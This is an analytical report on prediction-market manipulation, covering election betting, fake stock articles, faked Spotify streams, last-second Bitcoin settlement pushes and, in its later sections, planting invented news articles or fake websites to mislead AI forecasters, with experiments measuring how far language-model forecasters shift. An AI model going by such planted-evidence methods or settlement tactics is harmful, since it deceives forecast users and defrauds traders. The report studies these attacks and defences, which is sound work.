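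To learn more about the trader's motive, investigators would need to see his other investments, research, messages and political donations, which are not in the market's records. Even these might not settle the question, because someone can believe that a candidate will win and also hope that a high price will help the candidate win.

### Did they lose money?

Economists who defend prediction markets say that manipulators usually lose money. We know the profit or loss of only two of the traders in these cases, and it isn't certain that either was a manipulator. The Romney backer lost $6.88 million, and the Trump backer made more than $80 million.

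At TradeSports, the result depends on what the seller did next:

- If he bought the contracts back immediately, Rhode and Strumpf estimate that he lost at least $2,700 on the October attack. The same tactic in September would have made at most $1,600.
- If he kept his position until Bush won, he lost about $23,000 on the October contracts and $29,000 on the September ones, assuming that he made all the sales.

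If Kerry had won, the same seller would have kept the full $21,000 from October and $40,000 from September. Most of the gain or loss came from the election result, and very little came from the bad prices he had accepted.

The same is true of the Romney backer. He traded about 2.06 million contracts that each paid $10, and paid roughly 33 cents for each dollar he would receive if Romney won. If Betfair's price was right and he was overpaying by 5 to 10 cents per dollar of payout, his expected loss was between $1 million and $2 million. The rest of his loss was bad luck, and a Romney victory would have earned him nearly $14 million.

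Both estimates of expected loss support the claim that manipulators lose money by distorting prices. The estimates are more useful than the final profits because luck affects them less. If manipulators pay 55 cents for contracts worth 50, they lose 5 cents per contract on average. But each contract pays either a dollar or nothing, so it would take about 400 independent elections for the average loss to be two standard errors from zero. The estimates do depend on a trustworthy price for comparison. If the Romney backer knew something that Betfair's traders didn't, his expected loss was smaller.

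The old Wall Street markets give the claim less support. Alleged manipulators typically pushed up the price of a favourite, and favourites were underpriced. Someone who bought a $1 contract on the favourite at every quoted price in the last 90 days of each campaign would have made an average of 5.6 cents per contract, after the 5% commission on winnings. A partisan could therefore have paid a few cents above the market price to push it up and still have made money.

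A loyal Democrat who bought the Democratic candidate at every quote would have done worse, losing about 2.5 cents per contract after commission, with gains in presidential races and heavy losses in races for governor. These figures are calculated from newspaper odds, and nobody has the accounts of the bettors whom the newspapers accused. They rest on only 52 elections, so a few surprising results could have changed them considerably.

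The known cases probably exaggerate how quickly prices recover from manipulation, because successful attempts are harder to identify. People notice a sudden jump that quickly disappears and call it manipulation, but if the price stays at its new level, they are more likely to assume that the buyer knew something. The known cases may also understate manipulators' profits, since a manipulator who backs the winner may get a reputation as a brilliant forecaster.

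The record is also biased in the other direction. It omits some complete failures, because attempts that never moved the price are unlikely to attract accusations. We can't tell which omission matters more.

Small attempts to move prices may go unrecorded. For example, someone looking for suspicious jumps would have had little reason to pick out Rasooly and Rozzi's bets on Manifold.

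## False news and rigged settlement in markets

The suspected manipulators in those elections moved prices by trading. Other traders could still read accurate news about the candidates, and the contracts paid out according to an honest count. Other manipulators falsify the news traders read or the result that determines who gets paid. False news makes a wrong price harder to correct, and a false result can make correcting it unprofitable even for traders who know the truth.

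### False articles about companies

Much of the evidence on planted news comes from the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated paid articles that promoted companies' shares with false claims, which gave researchers a set of articles they knew to be fake. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) found in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* that the fake articles increased trading by small investors and raised share prices.

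The effect of fake articles on share prices depended on the company's size. An early draft by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, *Fake News in Financial Markets*, reported that the articles strongly moved the prices of small firms, but not those of large firms, and that the small firms' prices later reversed. The effect was stronger for volatile companies with many small shareholders and little media coverage, where fewer people were likely to check the claims. The draft also reported a permanent fall in price for mid-size firms, which is odd because the articles were meant to promote shares. Another draft, Kogan and colleagues' *Fake News*, also found a temporary effect for small firms and none for large ones.

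A single article can do far more damage than these averages suggest. In 2018 a writer using the name Rota Fortunae claimed on the investment site Seeking Alpha that Farmland Partners might have invented much of its earnings and could become insolvent. Moss reports in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* that the company denied the claims, but its shares fell by about 40%.

Researchers disagree about how accurately share prices respond to false articles. Moss cites a 2022 version of Kogan and colleagues' work as finding that investors react as strongly to fake financial news as to real news. But *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which also used SEC cases, concluded that the market seemed to price fake articles correctly. The fake articles attracted more attention than legitimate ones. Commenters showed no ability to spot them, and Seeking Alpha's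 editors showed only a modest ability.

Prices could still be right if a few traders with enough money could tell fake articles from real ones. This is plausible, because the same study found that machine-learning programs could identify the fakes from their wording.

When the SEC made the fraud public, small investors traded less on all news from these platforms, including legitimate articles. Kogan and colleagues found that, for small firms, trading volume fell by 23.5% and price volatility by 1.3%. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, the expectation of manipulation attracts informed traders. Here the discovery of fraud reduced small investors' trading, and if they were mostly noise traders, informed traders had less to gain from staying. Prices didn't necessarily become less accurate, since some of the lost trading may have been based on bad information.

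### Checking a rumour

Suppose a contract on a chief executive resigning by December correctly trades at 10 cents. A manipulator buys some, publishes a false report that she is leaving, and sells when the price reaches 30 cents. Another trader calls the company and learns that the report is false. She can now buy "no" shares for 70 cents that are worth 90 cents on average. If checking the story cost her $100, she needs to spend at least $350 on 500 shares to expect to recover that cost.

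She earns this money from the people who believed the report. The manipulator has already sold at a profit, so her trades correct the price without costing him money, unlike in Hanson and Oprea's model.

Some claims are also impossible to check. George Santos, a former congressman, bet in February 2026 on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He traded on Kalshi, a US prediction-market exchange. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union Event Contract* (2026) gives the sequence:

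- From 12 to 22 February he bought "yes" contracts. He then asked on social media which suit he should wear to the speech, and sold at a profit after the price rose.
- On 23 February he posted that his trip had become a nightmare, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would be there, and it rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying "no" contracts.
- On 24 February, the day of the speech, he posted that he was watching it on an airport television. The "no" price rose and he sold.

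This was the first manipulation case involving a prediction market for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets. Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay the same amount as a penalty and stop trading for three years. Kalshi found in its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) that some of his statements were false or misleading and had moved prices. It banned him permanently and fined him $71,356, about four times his profit.

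Other traders could have noticed that he kept changing his story, but they couldn't have found a better source, because he was the one deciding whether to go. Paying for research doesn't help much in a market like this.

Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online disinformation, argues that prediction markets encourage false stories on a much larger scale, because people who produce low-quality content can see from the open contracts which rumours people are betting on. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) found about 1,500 posts between November 2025 and April 2026 falsely alleging that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy. The posts peaked in late March, when the price of a bankruptcy contract on Polymarket also jumped.

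The incentive is real, but these examples are weak evidence that anyone acted on it. Beyond Meat published its quarterly results at the same time, which could explain both the posts and the price. Alethea also counted 1,600 posts alleging that Tim Cook was stepping down as Apple's chief executive, but Apple announced in April 2026 that he would, so anyone who bought the contract because of those rumours made money. Alethea says explicitly that it is not claiming a causal relationship between the bets and the posts, and it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about them.

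### Betting on a false result

A false rumour about Beyond Meat doesn't change whether the company files for bankruptcy, so a trader who knows the rumour is false can bet against it and profit when the contract settles. A false settlement removes that profit because the contract pays according to the recorded result.

Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a song tops a chart. The song has a 2% chance of doing so honestly, and there is a 60% chance that somebody will successfully fake enough plays to put it there. If f is the chance of successful fraud and p is the honest chance, a yes share is worth

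f + (1 − f) × p

which is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.02, or about 61 cents. Now suppose a trader learns for certain that the song cannot win honestly. She values a yes share at 60 cents instead of 61, so all her research into what people are listening to is worth 1 cent a share. If she ignores the fraud and sells at 30 cents because she knows the song is unpopular, she expects to lose 30 cents on each share.

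If she discovers the fraud early, while the price is still 2 cents, she profits most by buying yes shares alongside the manipulator. Her trades make the price a better forecast of the published chart but a worse forecast of what people actually played. Well-informed traders then push the price away from the truth, the opposite of the role Hanson and Oprea give them.

### A song that reached number one

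In June 2026, Kalshi had a contract on which songs would reach number one on Spotify's US chart by the end of the month. On 29 June, Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" reached number one after its plays increased by about 70% in a day. Spotify confirmed that the streams were not from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026).

Spotify removed more than 500,000 plays, which dropped the song to fourth place, but Kalshi had already paid the winners. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit after suspicious Kalshi activity* (2026) reports about $3 million in trading in the market and no suggestion that Todd or his team took part. People who backed the song in the week before would have made about 20 times their stake, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*.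 Spotify's statement shows that the plays were fake, but not who bought them or whether that person had bet on the song. Kalshi told reporters it was investigating.

*‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026) describes a trader who spotted fraud before Kalshi paid out but still lost. He had bet that several songs would not reach number one. Over the weekend, he noticed that two of them, by Olivia Dean and Drake, were gaining plays only in the United States. Of roughly 200 songs on the chart, 195 lost plays between Saturday and Sunday, as usual, while those two rose sharply. He sent his evidence to Spotify and Kalshi and asked Kalshi to delay payment.

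The next day the winner was "Earrings", a song he hadn't suspected, and he lost $4,500. He knew that someone was faking plays, but not which song to buy. He warned Kalshi again. Its head of enforcement replied that only Spotify could verify the numbers. By Davies's account, Kalshi paid out minutes later.

Davies has an obvious interest in blaming Kalshi, but his main criticism is persuasive. If only Spotify could verify the numbers, Kalshi had a good reason to wait for Spotify. But Davies also says that Spotify never revises its daily charts, so even if Kalshi had waited, the contract would have needed a rule for results that the source later disowns.

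Traders can also target the physical instruments used to settle a market. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) reports that French authorities investigated whether someone had tampered with a weather device at a Paris airport to win a Polymarket bet on the temperature.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The most detailed evidence on settlement manipulation comes from a series of Bitcoin contracts that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. Each contract pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at or above its price at the start, and a new contract opens every five minutes. At first, the contracts settled on a single price reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

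A trader who holds the contract can try to change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the period ends. Kumar and Seppi described the same scheme for futures, but here only minutes separate the bet from the payout. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for it in trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

A manipulator could decide a close Polymarket contract on Bitcoin's price by moving that price slightly in the last few seconds. Bitcoin's price typically changed by less than 0.07% over the contract's full five minutes, so a tiny move could be enough. In a typical five minutes, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, but the manipulator only has to outweigh the Bitcoin trading in those last few seconds.

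After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds, relative to earlier in the period, was 50% higher than before Polymarket had any of these contracts. About a tenth of the price change in those ten seconds reversed in the next ten. In contracts still priced between 40 and 60 cents near the end, the late surge in imbalance was 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price change reversed. News does not easily explain this pattern, because it would have to arrive just before close contracts end and stop mattering ten seconds later.

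Dai and colleagues then picked out the 1,613 contracts with the most unusual late trading, a tenth of the total. They ranked contracts only by the size of the late imbalance on Binance relative to earlier in the same five minutes, not by which side won. The 10% cut-off is a convention, so 1,613 is not an estimate of how many contracts people manipulated.

Late pushes against the favourite often succeeded. The table shows how often the underdog won, before and after Polymarket changed the settlement rule in August:

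| Favourite's price near the end | No large push, Feb–Apr | Push for underdog, Feb–Apr | No large push, Aug–Oct | Push for underdog, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

In the last row, underdogs won 34% of the time in the pushed contracts. If prices had been accurate, they would have won only 10% of the time even if every favourite had cost 90 cents. The two groups of contracts may differ within that price range, with more 91-cent favourites in one and more 99-cent favourites in the other, but that would not explain a rate of 34%. If the favourites cost 95 cents, the market's expected Brier score in the pushed contracts was about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would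 have scored.

The win rates alone don't show intent, because any large purchase of Bitcoin helps the "up" side whatever the buyer's reason. Someone who had sold "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin as a hedge. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge. A hedger would also probably buy gradually as his exposure grew, but the buying came in a burst at the end. Together with the surge in close contracts, these points make deliberate manipulation the most likely explanation for much of the late trading.

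Traders on Binance corrected Bitcoin's price, and whoever sold to the manipulator at the inflated price could profit when it fell back. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism worked to that extent. But the correction came seconds after the contract settled, too late to help the people who had bet against the manipulator. They could have protected themselves only by pushing Bitcoin's price the opposite way before the deadline, and the trader with more money would usually win that contest.

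### Who lost money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each of about 243,000 wallets between February and April. They classed 821 as manipulators because each had traded in at least five of the contracts with large late pushes and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Before fees, the groups' results were:

| | Contracts with a large late push | Other contracts |
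|---|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| 227 market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else, mostly small traders | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

As a group, small traders lost $4,715 per contract when there was a large push, compared with $221 otherwise. Market makers lost little, probably because they withdrew many of their offers from close contracts near the end.

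The $8.2 million probably includes some luck, although it leaves out any manipulators who failed. The researchers chose the 821 wallets for their profits, so the group was bound to have done well, and because one trader's gain is another's loss, the remaining traders were bound to have lost. Traders who were merely lucky in the pushed contracts would also have made large profits there and little elsewhere. The trading records don't link Polymarket wallets to Binance accounts, so nobody can tell whether the winners were the people buying Bitcoin.

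In Dai and colleagues' model, ordinary traders can lose even when they never trade with a manipulator. Bitcoin's market makers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to influence the contract, so they raise the price less. Someone who holds an "up" contract then benefits less from honest late buying. In their numerical example, such a trader pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out 47% of the time, although by their formulas the manipulator takes part in only about 4% of contracts.

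### The effect on Bitcoin's price

The model also predicts that manipulation makes Bitcoin's price at settlement less informative. Market makers can learn less about Bitcoin's value from late orders when some of those orders come from people who only want to win a bet.

This seems to contradict Hanson and Oprea, but Dai and colleagues assume a fixed probability that an informed trader arrives, so higher profits can't attract more informed traders. In their model, the manipulator can also take a place in the final moments that an informed trader might have filled, which reduces accuracy even if she never pushes the price. Their assumption is reasonable for a ten-second window, which is too short for anyone to do new research. Over months, better-informed traders might enter the market to profit from the manipulator's pushes.

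The data do show brief harm, since part of the late price change was an error that disappeared within seconds. Meanwhile, offers to buy and sell Bitcoin near the current price increased by about 5% at the end of each period. This also fits the model, because market makers lose less when they trade with someone who has no information. A market can therefore become easier to trade in while its price becomes a worse guide to value. It is unknown whether five-minute contracts made Bitcoin's price less accurate for more than a few seconds.

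### Longer contracts and averaged prices

A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from the level that decides the bet. In Dai and colleagues' model, a last-minute push on the price matters only if earlier buy and sell orders have nearly cancelled out. If 30% of those orders come from informed traders, this happens half the time after one order, 15% of the time after ten and 7% after twenty.

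Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule, but the late imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7% when the contract settled, with no reversal afterwards.

Polymarket also began settling these contracts on a time-weighted average price on 7 August 2026, after Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June and Bloomberg reported it in July. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average over 60 seconds. A manipulator who raises the price by 0.06% for the last ten seconds now raises the settlement price by only 0.01%.

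The researchers compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. The late imbalance fell from 30% above its original level to 13%, and the extra surge in close contracts disappeared. Large pushes no longer helped the underdog, as the table of win rates shows. The researchers found little sign that manipulators were spreading their trades over the full minute.

Profits also fell. The 921 wallets that met the definition of a manipulator before the change had made $7.4 million on contracts with large pushes, but they made only $8,000 on them afterwards. Profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because traders chosen for their past profits tend to do worse later, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. The disappearance of the surge in close contracts is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting traders who had profited.

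Press coverage may also have scared off some manipulators, but the new rule gives a direct reason for the pushes to stop working. The rule makes manipulation more expensive, but someone with a large enough bet could still find it worthwhile to hold up Bitcoin's price for a whole minute.

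## What changes when there is nobody to bet against

Polymarket's new settlement rule made manipulation less profitable by making the result more expensive to move. Someone who plants a false article for an AI forecaster doesn't trade, so he avoids that expense and no counterparty can profit from it. The part of Hanson and Oprea's argument in which the manipulator's losses reward informed traders therefore doesn't apply. One of the argument's other conditions can still hold, because a lone forecaster can expect people to try to mislead it.

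### A big lie costs no more than a small one

Under Hanson's formula with b at $1,000, a manipulator who pushes a correct price from 15% to 31% expects to lose $68. Pushing it to 64%, about three times as far, raises the expected loss to $513, more than seven times as much. A false article costs about the same to write however far it moves an AI forecast, and its author doesn't have to pay again to keep the forecast there.

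He may have other costs, such as the penalties Santos paid, but only if somebody catches him. That money doesn't go to anyone for improving the forecast.

The cost of moving a price can also make an honest trader believable. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a drug company that sells flu vaccines. If a health agency orders vaccines according to a market's forecast, the company gains from a high forecast whether or not it expects a bad flu season.

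Suppose the company thinks a bad season is 70% likely if its own data suggest one and 30% likely if they don't. In a market with b at $1,000, pushing the price to 90% would leave it $154 worse off than trading on its true belief in the first case and $1,033 worse off in the second. If being believed is worth $500 to the company, it will make the push only when its data suggest a bad season, so other traders can trust the push.

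These figures are only an illustration, but Chen and colleagues prove that such outcomes can exist when everyone knows about the company's motive. They compare them to Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers take costly education to distinguish themselves from less able ones. An article predicting a bad flu season offers no similar reassurance, since it is about as easy to write without the data as with it.

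Higher stakes may also make an AI forecaster's evidence worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can exaggerate it. As the reward for exaggerating grows, observers learn more from these people's behaviour about their skill at gaming the system and less about the underlying facts. Showing the behaviour to more observers can therefore leave the existing ones less well informed. If this applies to AI forecasters, a system could become less accurate as it became more popular, because more people would have a reason to plant evidence for it to find.

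### Who gains from correcting the forecast

A market pays people to correct known errors in public information. In *Public Information Bias and Prediction Market Accuracy*, Gruca and Berg found that real-money markets on seven local elections in the United States were significantly more accurate than pre-election polls. They propose that markets improve on public information when traders know how it is biased, because removing the bias is profitable. Seven elections is a small sample, but the incentive is clear, since a trader who knows that polls overstate a candidate's support can bet against that candidate at a good price.

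Someone who discovers that an AI forecaster has relied on a false article cannot make such a bet. She can tell the operator, but she earns nothing unless the operator pays her. If other people have been trading on the AI's forecasts, she can bet against them, but this corrects the market's price without changing the AI's forecast.

Having counterparties doesn't guarantee a correction, of course, as the laboratory market of Deck and colleagues showed.

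The operator of an AI forecaster has some reason to correct it, since customers presumably want accurate forecasts. How much the operator will spend on this depends on how customers reward accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster expects its best score when it reports its true belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that proper rules differ in how much costly research they encourage. In its example, an expert can pay to flip a coin before forecasting how it will land next, and the number of flips worth paying for depends on which proper rule is used. An operator can therefore have good reason to report its forecasts honestly but little reason to check the articles behind them.

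### Whether the attack brings in information

In the Kyle example, the manipulator's losses paid for a third trader's research, but a planted article doesn't fund any extra research by an AI forecaster. It can even reduce the genuine evidence the forecaster reads. The basic version of Lu and Zhang's forecaster keeps at most ten articles, so a planted article can replace a genuine one.

False stories sometimes bring out facts, as when Farmland Partners publicly denied the claims about its earnings. But a denial mostly just rebuts the false story, so at best it tends to return the forecaster to its earlier belief. It may not do even that, because an insolvent company might issue the same denial.

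### Whether the forecaster expects it

A lone forecaster can, in principle, correct for manipulation. If a manipulator published exactly one false report on every question, an AI forecaster could count the reports and subtract one, as Kyle's market makers subtract the purchases they expect from a candidate's supporters.

The damage to forecasts comes from planted evidence that the forecaster can't predict. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator helps a market because he is unpredictable, but when nobody is trading, unpredictability only makes the evidence harder to interpret.

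So far, AI forecasters don't seem to allow much for planted information. Lu and Zhang found that their system ignored who had supposedly published an article. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that models' written reasoning rarely contained any doubt about an invented event.

### A planted report

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an event has a 15% chance of happening. A certain kind of news report appears with probability 0.5 if the event is going to happen and 0.05 if it isn't. Then a manipulator arrives who wants a high forecast. He doesn't know whether the event will happen, so he plants such a report with probability 0.2 either way. The forecaster can't tell his reports from genuine ones and sees only whether at least one has appeared.

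It helps to imagine 10,000 such questions:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Share that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,500 | 8,500 | 15% |
| Report appears, honest news | 750 | 425 | 64% |
| Report appears, with planting | 900 | 2,040 | 31% |
| No report, honest news | 750 | 8,075 | 8.5% |
| No report, with planting | 600 | 6,460 | 8.5% |

The manipulator adds a report to a fifth of the questions that lacked one, which comes to 150 questions where the event happens and 1,615 where it doesn't. Most of his reports are misleading because most of the events don't happen. The right forecast falls from 64% to 31% when a report appears and stays at 8.5% when none does.

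If events given probability p happen a share p of the time, their average Brier score is p(1 − p). The expected scores are:

- Honest news: 0.1175 × 0.638 × 0.362 + 0.8825 × 0.085 × 0.915 = 0.027 + 0.069 = 0.096
- Planting, with a forecaster who allows for it: 0.294 × 0.306 × 0.694 + 0.706 × 0.085 × 0.915 = 0.062 + 0.055 = 0.117
- Planting, with a forecaster who still answers 64% after a report: 0.09 × 0.362² + 0.204 × 0.638² + 0.055 = 0.012 + 0.083 + 0.055 = 0.150
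- Ignoring the news and always answering 15%: 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275

If planting is more likely than a genuine report, the forecaster that doesn't allow for planting would do better to ignore the news. This holds when there is a single report that either appears or doesn't. Here a genuine report appears on 11.75% of questions, so a manipulator needs to plant reports only slightly more often than that to have this effect. The forecaster that allows for planting never does worse than it would by ignoring the news, because it gives reports less weight as they become less reliable.

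To do this, the forecaster needs to know roughly how often people plant reports, which it may have to guess. Suspicion makes its forecasts worse if nobody is planting anything. If it wrongly expects planting and answers 31% after a genuine report, it scores 0.109 instead of 0.096. That loss of 0.013 is smaller than the loss of 0.032 from trusting reports when a manipulator is active. Between these two policies, suspicion is better whenever the chance of an active manipulator is above about 29%. The managers in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* faced a similar trade-off when they didn't know whether anyone was manipulating the price.

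The manipulator may also adjust to the forecaster. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) showed that data become less informative when decisions depend on them more, because people then have more reason to manipulate them. A decision-maker should therefore commit in advance to giving the data less weight than will seem best once the data arrive.

For example, suppose the chance of planting is proportional to how far a report raises the forecast, and is 20% when the forecaster answers 31%. If the forecaster commits to answering 27% instead, planting falls to about 17% and its expected score improves from 0.1174 to 0.1167. The gain is tiny, and the policy is awkward to keep because, with less planting, the chance of the event after a report is 33%, so the forecaster must give a number it knows is too low.

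### Why random planting can't improve the forecast

The forecaster's loss in this example doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Anyone with the honest news could imitate the manipulator by rolling a five-sided die for each question and inserting a false report whenever it came up 1. Planting that is unrelated to the truth therefore can't let a forecaster do anything it couldn't already do with the honest news and a die.

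Statisticians call this kind of random corruption garbling. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a garbled signal is never more useful than the original for any decision.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that if a forecaster uses its information correctly, having more of it can't worsen its expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score. To apply this to planted reports, imagine a second forecaster that sees the same reports and also has a list of the false ones. It has more information, so its expected score is at least as good as the first forecaster's. But the list is useful only for identifying which reports to disregard, so the second forecaster's forecasts are the same as they would be with honest news.

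The same logic applies to Kyle's market, where a manipulator's unpredictable trades garble the total orders that market makers see. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule out an improvement there, because the improvement comes from new information that another trader pays for. A lone forecaster could benefit in the same way only if the attack led somebody to find out more about the event.

### When planted evidence can help

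The theorem assumes that the planting is unrelated to what will happen. But a manipulator who knows the outcome can reveal some of what he knows through what he publishes, for example by inventing a source for a story he knows to be true. If he planted reports on a fifth of the events that were going to happen and on no others, the expected score would improve from 0.096 to 0.085, even for a forecaster who took every report as genuine.

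A manipulator's lies can be informative to a forecaster who knows his habits. Suppose he plants reports only when he knows that the event won't happen. If he does this a fifth of the time, the score worsens to 0.122. If he does it every time, the absence of a report proves that the event will happen, and a forecaster who understands this scores 0.069. He would have to lie about 95% of the time before his lies were as useful to such a forecaster as honest news. A forecaster who believed all his reports would score 0.419, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

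The theorem also assumes that the forecaster already uses its evidence as well as possible, which real systems don't. Without any attack, Lu and Zhang's best forecaster scored 0.184, worse than the 0.1275 it would have scored by answering 15% to every question, although nobody could have known in advance that exactly 15% of the events would happen. Its forecasts were too high on average, so false articles that pushed them down slightly improved its score by luck. A manipulator who wanted higher forecasts would have made the bias worse.

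Average accuracy can also stay almost the same even if forecasts largely follow the attacker's guess. Zhang and Stadie found that it barely changed under attack, because accuracy rose when the attacker's chosen direction happened to be right and fell when it was wrong.

*An operator who buys better sources* is the exception closest to Hanson and Oprea's mechanism. Checking whether each report is genuine can only bring the score back to 0.096. A new source of information about the event can do better. Suppose the operator can buy a second report that is as informative as the first and that nobody can fake:

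| | Honest news | With planting |
|---|---|---|
| First report only | 0.096 | 0.117 |
| Both reports | 0.077 | 0.089 |
| Improvement from the second | 0.019 | 0.028 |

The second report is worth more when the first is unreliable. If the operator values an improvement of 0.001 at $1 and the second report costs $25 per question, the operator will buy it only if it expects planting. The manipulator then prompts a purchase that improves the forecast from 0.096 to 0.089.

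In this example the operator is still worse off, because it pays $25 for the report and gains only about $7 worth of accuracy compared with honest news. In a market, the manipulator's losses would help cover that cost. An operator who doesn't expect planting won't buy the report, because it will think the improvement is worth only $19.

Better sources can also lead other people to publish less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) models people who try to influence a reader's beliefs. If disclosing verifiable information is costly, they may disclose less when the reader has better outside information, and the reader can end up worse off. For instance, a company might not publish its sales figures if it expects the forecaster to buy a good estimate. Kartik and colleagues did not find this problem in their model of costly falsification,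 which is closer to planted evidence.

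## Experiments that plant false news for AI forecasters

The harm planted evidence does in practice depends on how far real forecasters move when they read it. Two experiments from late 2026 measured this by adding invented articles to a news archive, letting AI forecasters read them, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Both are reported in preprints, and no one seems to have independently replicated either yet.

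### Fake websites and inserted evidence

Earlier tests were small. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that asks AI agents about future events. While developing it, the team built fake websites supporting unlikely answers to five questions, such as who would win the 2026 NBA basketball championship. They tried the sites on four commercial research agents, which search the web at length before answering. Three of the agents consistently gave the answers the sites supported, although they had read other sources too. Google's agent didn't cite the sites or change its forecasts.

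We can't learn much about ordinary use from this experiment, because each request pointed the agent to the fake site and described it as breaking news, and when an agent resisted, the team revised the site and tried again. Five questions are also too few to estimate a success rate, and Lu and Zhang reasonably call the evidence anecdotal.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) put fabricated evidence into the prompt of a small forecasting model to test whether its written reasoning would reveal the influence. The reasoning failed to reveal it in only 2.9% of cases. When they removed genuine articles that had strongly affected a forecast, in 23% of cases the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Someone who reads the reasoning can therefore often see that a forecast relies on a planted article, but still has to find out that the article is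 false.

### Five invented articles per question

Lu and Zhang took 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts of real events. Two-thirds of the questions came from Polymarket. The study's news archive held 17.4 million English-language articles from about 10,600 publishers.

*ForecastGym* (2026) found that repeating the same web searches after an event, even with date filters on, returned results that came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of questions. Lu and Zhang avoided this leak by using only articles that a web crawler had collected before the forecast date. They ignored the publication dates printed on the articles, some of which were as late as 2029.

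The researchers tested three forecasters, all using small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two of them, a basic version and a "calibrated" version, used the same model. The third used a model from a different family. The calibrated version had instructions to rely heavily on base rates (how often events of that kind happen) and to be sceptical of reports from a single source. It read at most five articles per question, while the basic version read up to ten.

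A language model then wrote false articles supporting a chosen answer to each question, and the researchers added them to the archive. In the harshest test, the five articles opposed whatever the forecaster had answered without them. The calibrated version gave these results:

| Articles added per question | Average change in the forecast | Opposed forecasts that reversed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
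| None | | | 0.184 |
| Five balanced | 0.07 towards "yes" | 23% to "yes", 24% to "no" | 0.227 |
| Five for "yes" | 0.29 towards "yes" | 77% | 0.432 |
| Five for "no" | 0.08 towards "no" | 65% | 0.177 |
| Five against the forecaster's own view | 0.35 away from that view | 73% | 0.372 |

Articles against the forecaster's own view doubled its Brier score, to well above the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Articles for "yes" made its forecasts even worse because 85% of the events didn't happen. For example, false articles raised the basic forecaster's estimate that Nice would win the French league from 25% to 85%, while the market price was 1%. Nice didn't win, so the Brier score on that question rose from 0.06 to 0.72.

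The articles for "no" slightly improved the average score because they pushed against the forecaster's lean towards "yes" (its average forecast had been 39%, and 15% of the events happened). But the improvement was much smaller than the correction of this bias should have produced. If every forecast had fallen by the same 0.077, the score would have improved by about

2 × 0.077 × (0.39 − 0.15) − 0.077² = 0.031

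to 0.153. It actually improved by 0.007. The articles moved some forecasts much further than others, and this unevenness cancelled most of the benefit.

### Separating the lie from the extra reading

The balanced articles in the table control for the effect of extra reading. Lu and Zhang found that their small models' average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five.

They therefore ran each forecaster again with five articles per question that gave equal weight to developments pointing each way. These raised the calibrated version's average forecast by 0.07. Comparing the false articles with the balanced ones shows how much of the change came from their slant:

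- Articles for "yes": 0.290 − 0.070 = 0.220
- Articles for "no": 0.077 + 0.070 = 0.147

The second line adds the 0.07 because the articles for "no" had to offset a push toward "yes". The effect of their slant was therefore nearly twice the raw figure.

When the articles opposed the forecaster's own view, the control accounted for more of the change, about 0.11 of the 0.35. High and low forecasts tend to move towards the middle when anything changes, and in this test that was always the direction the manipulator was pushing.

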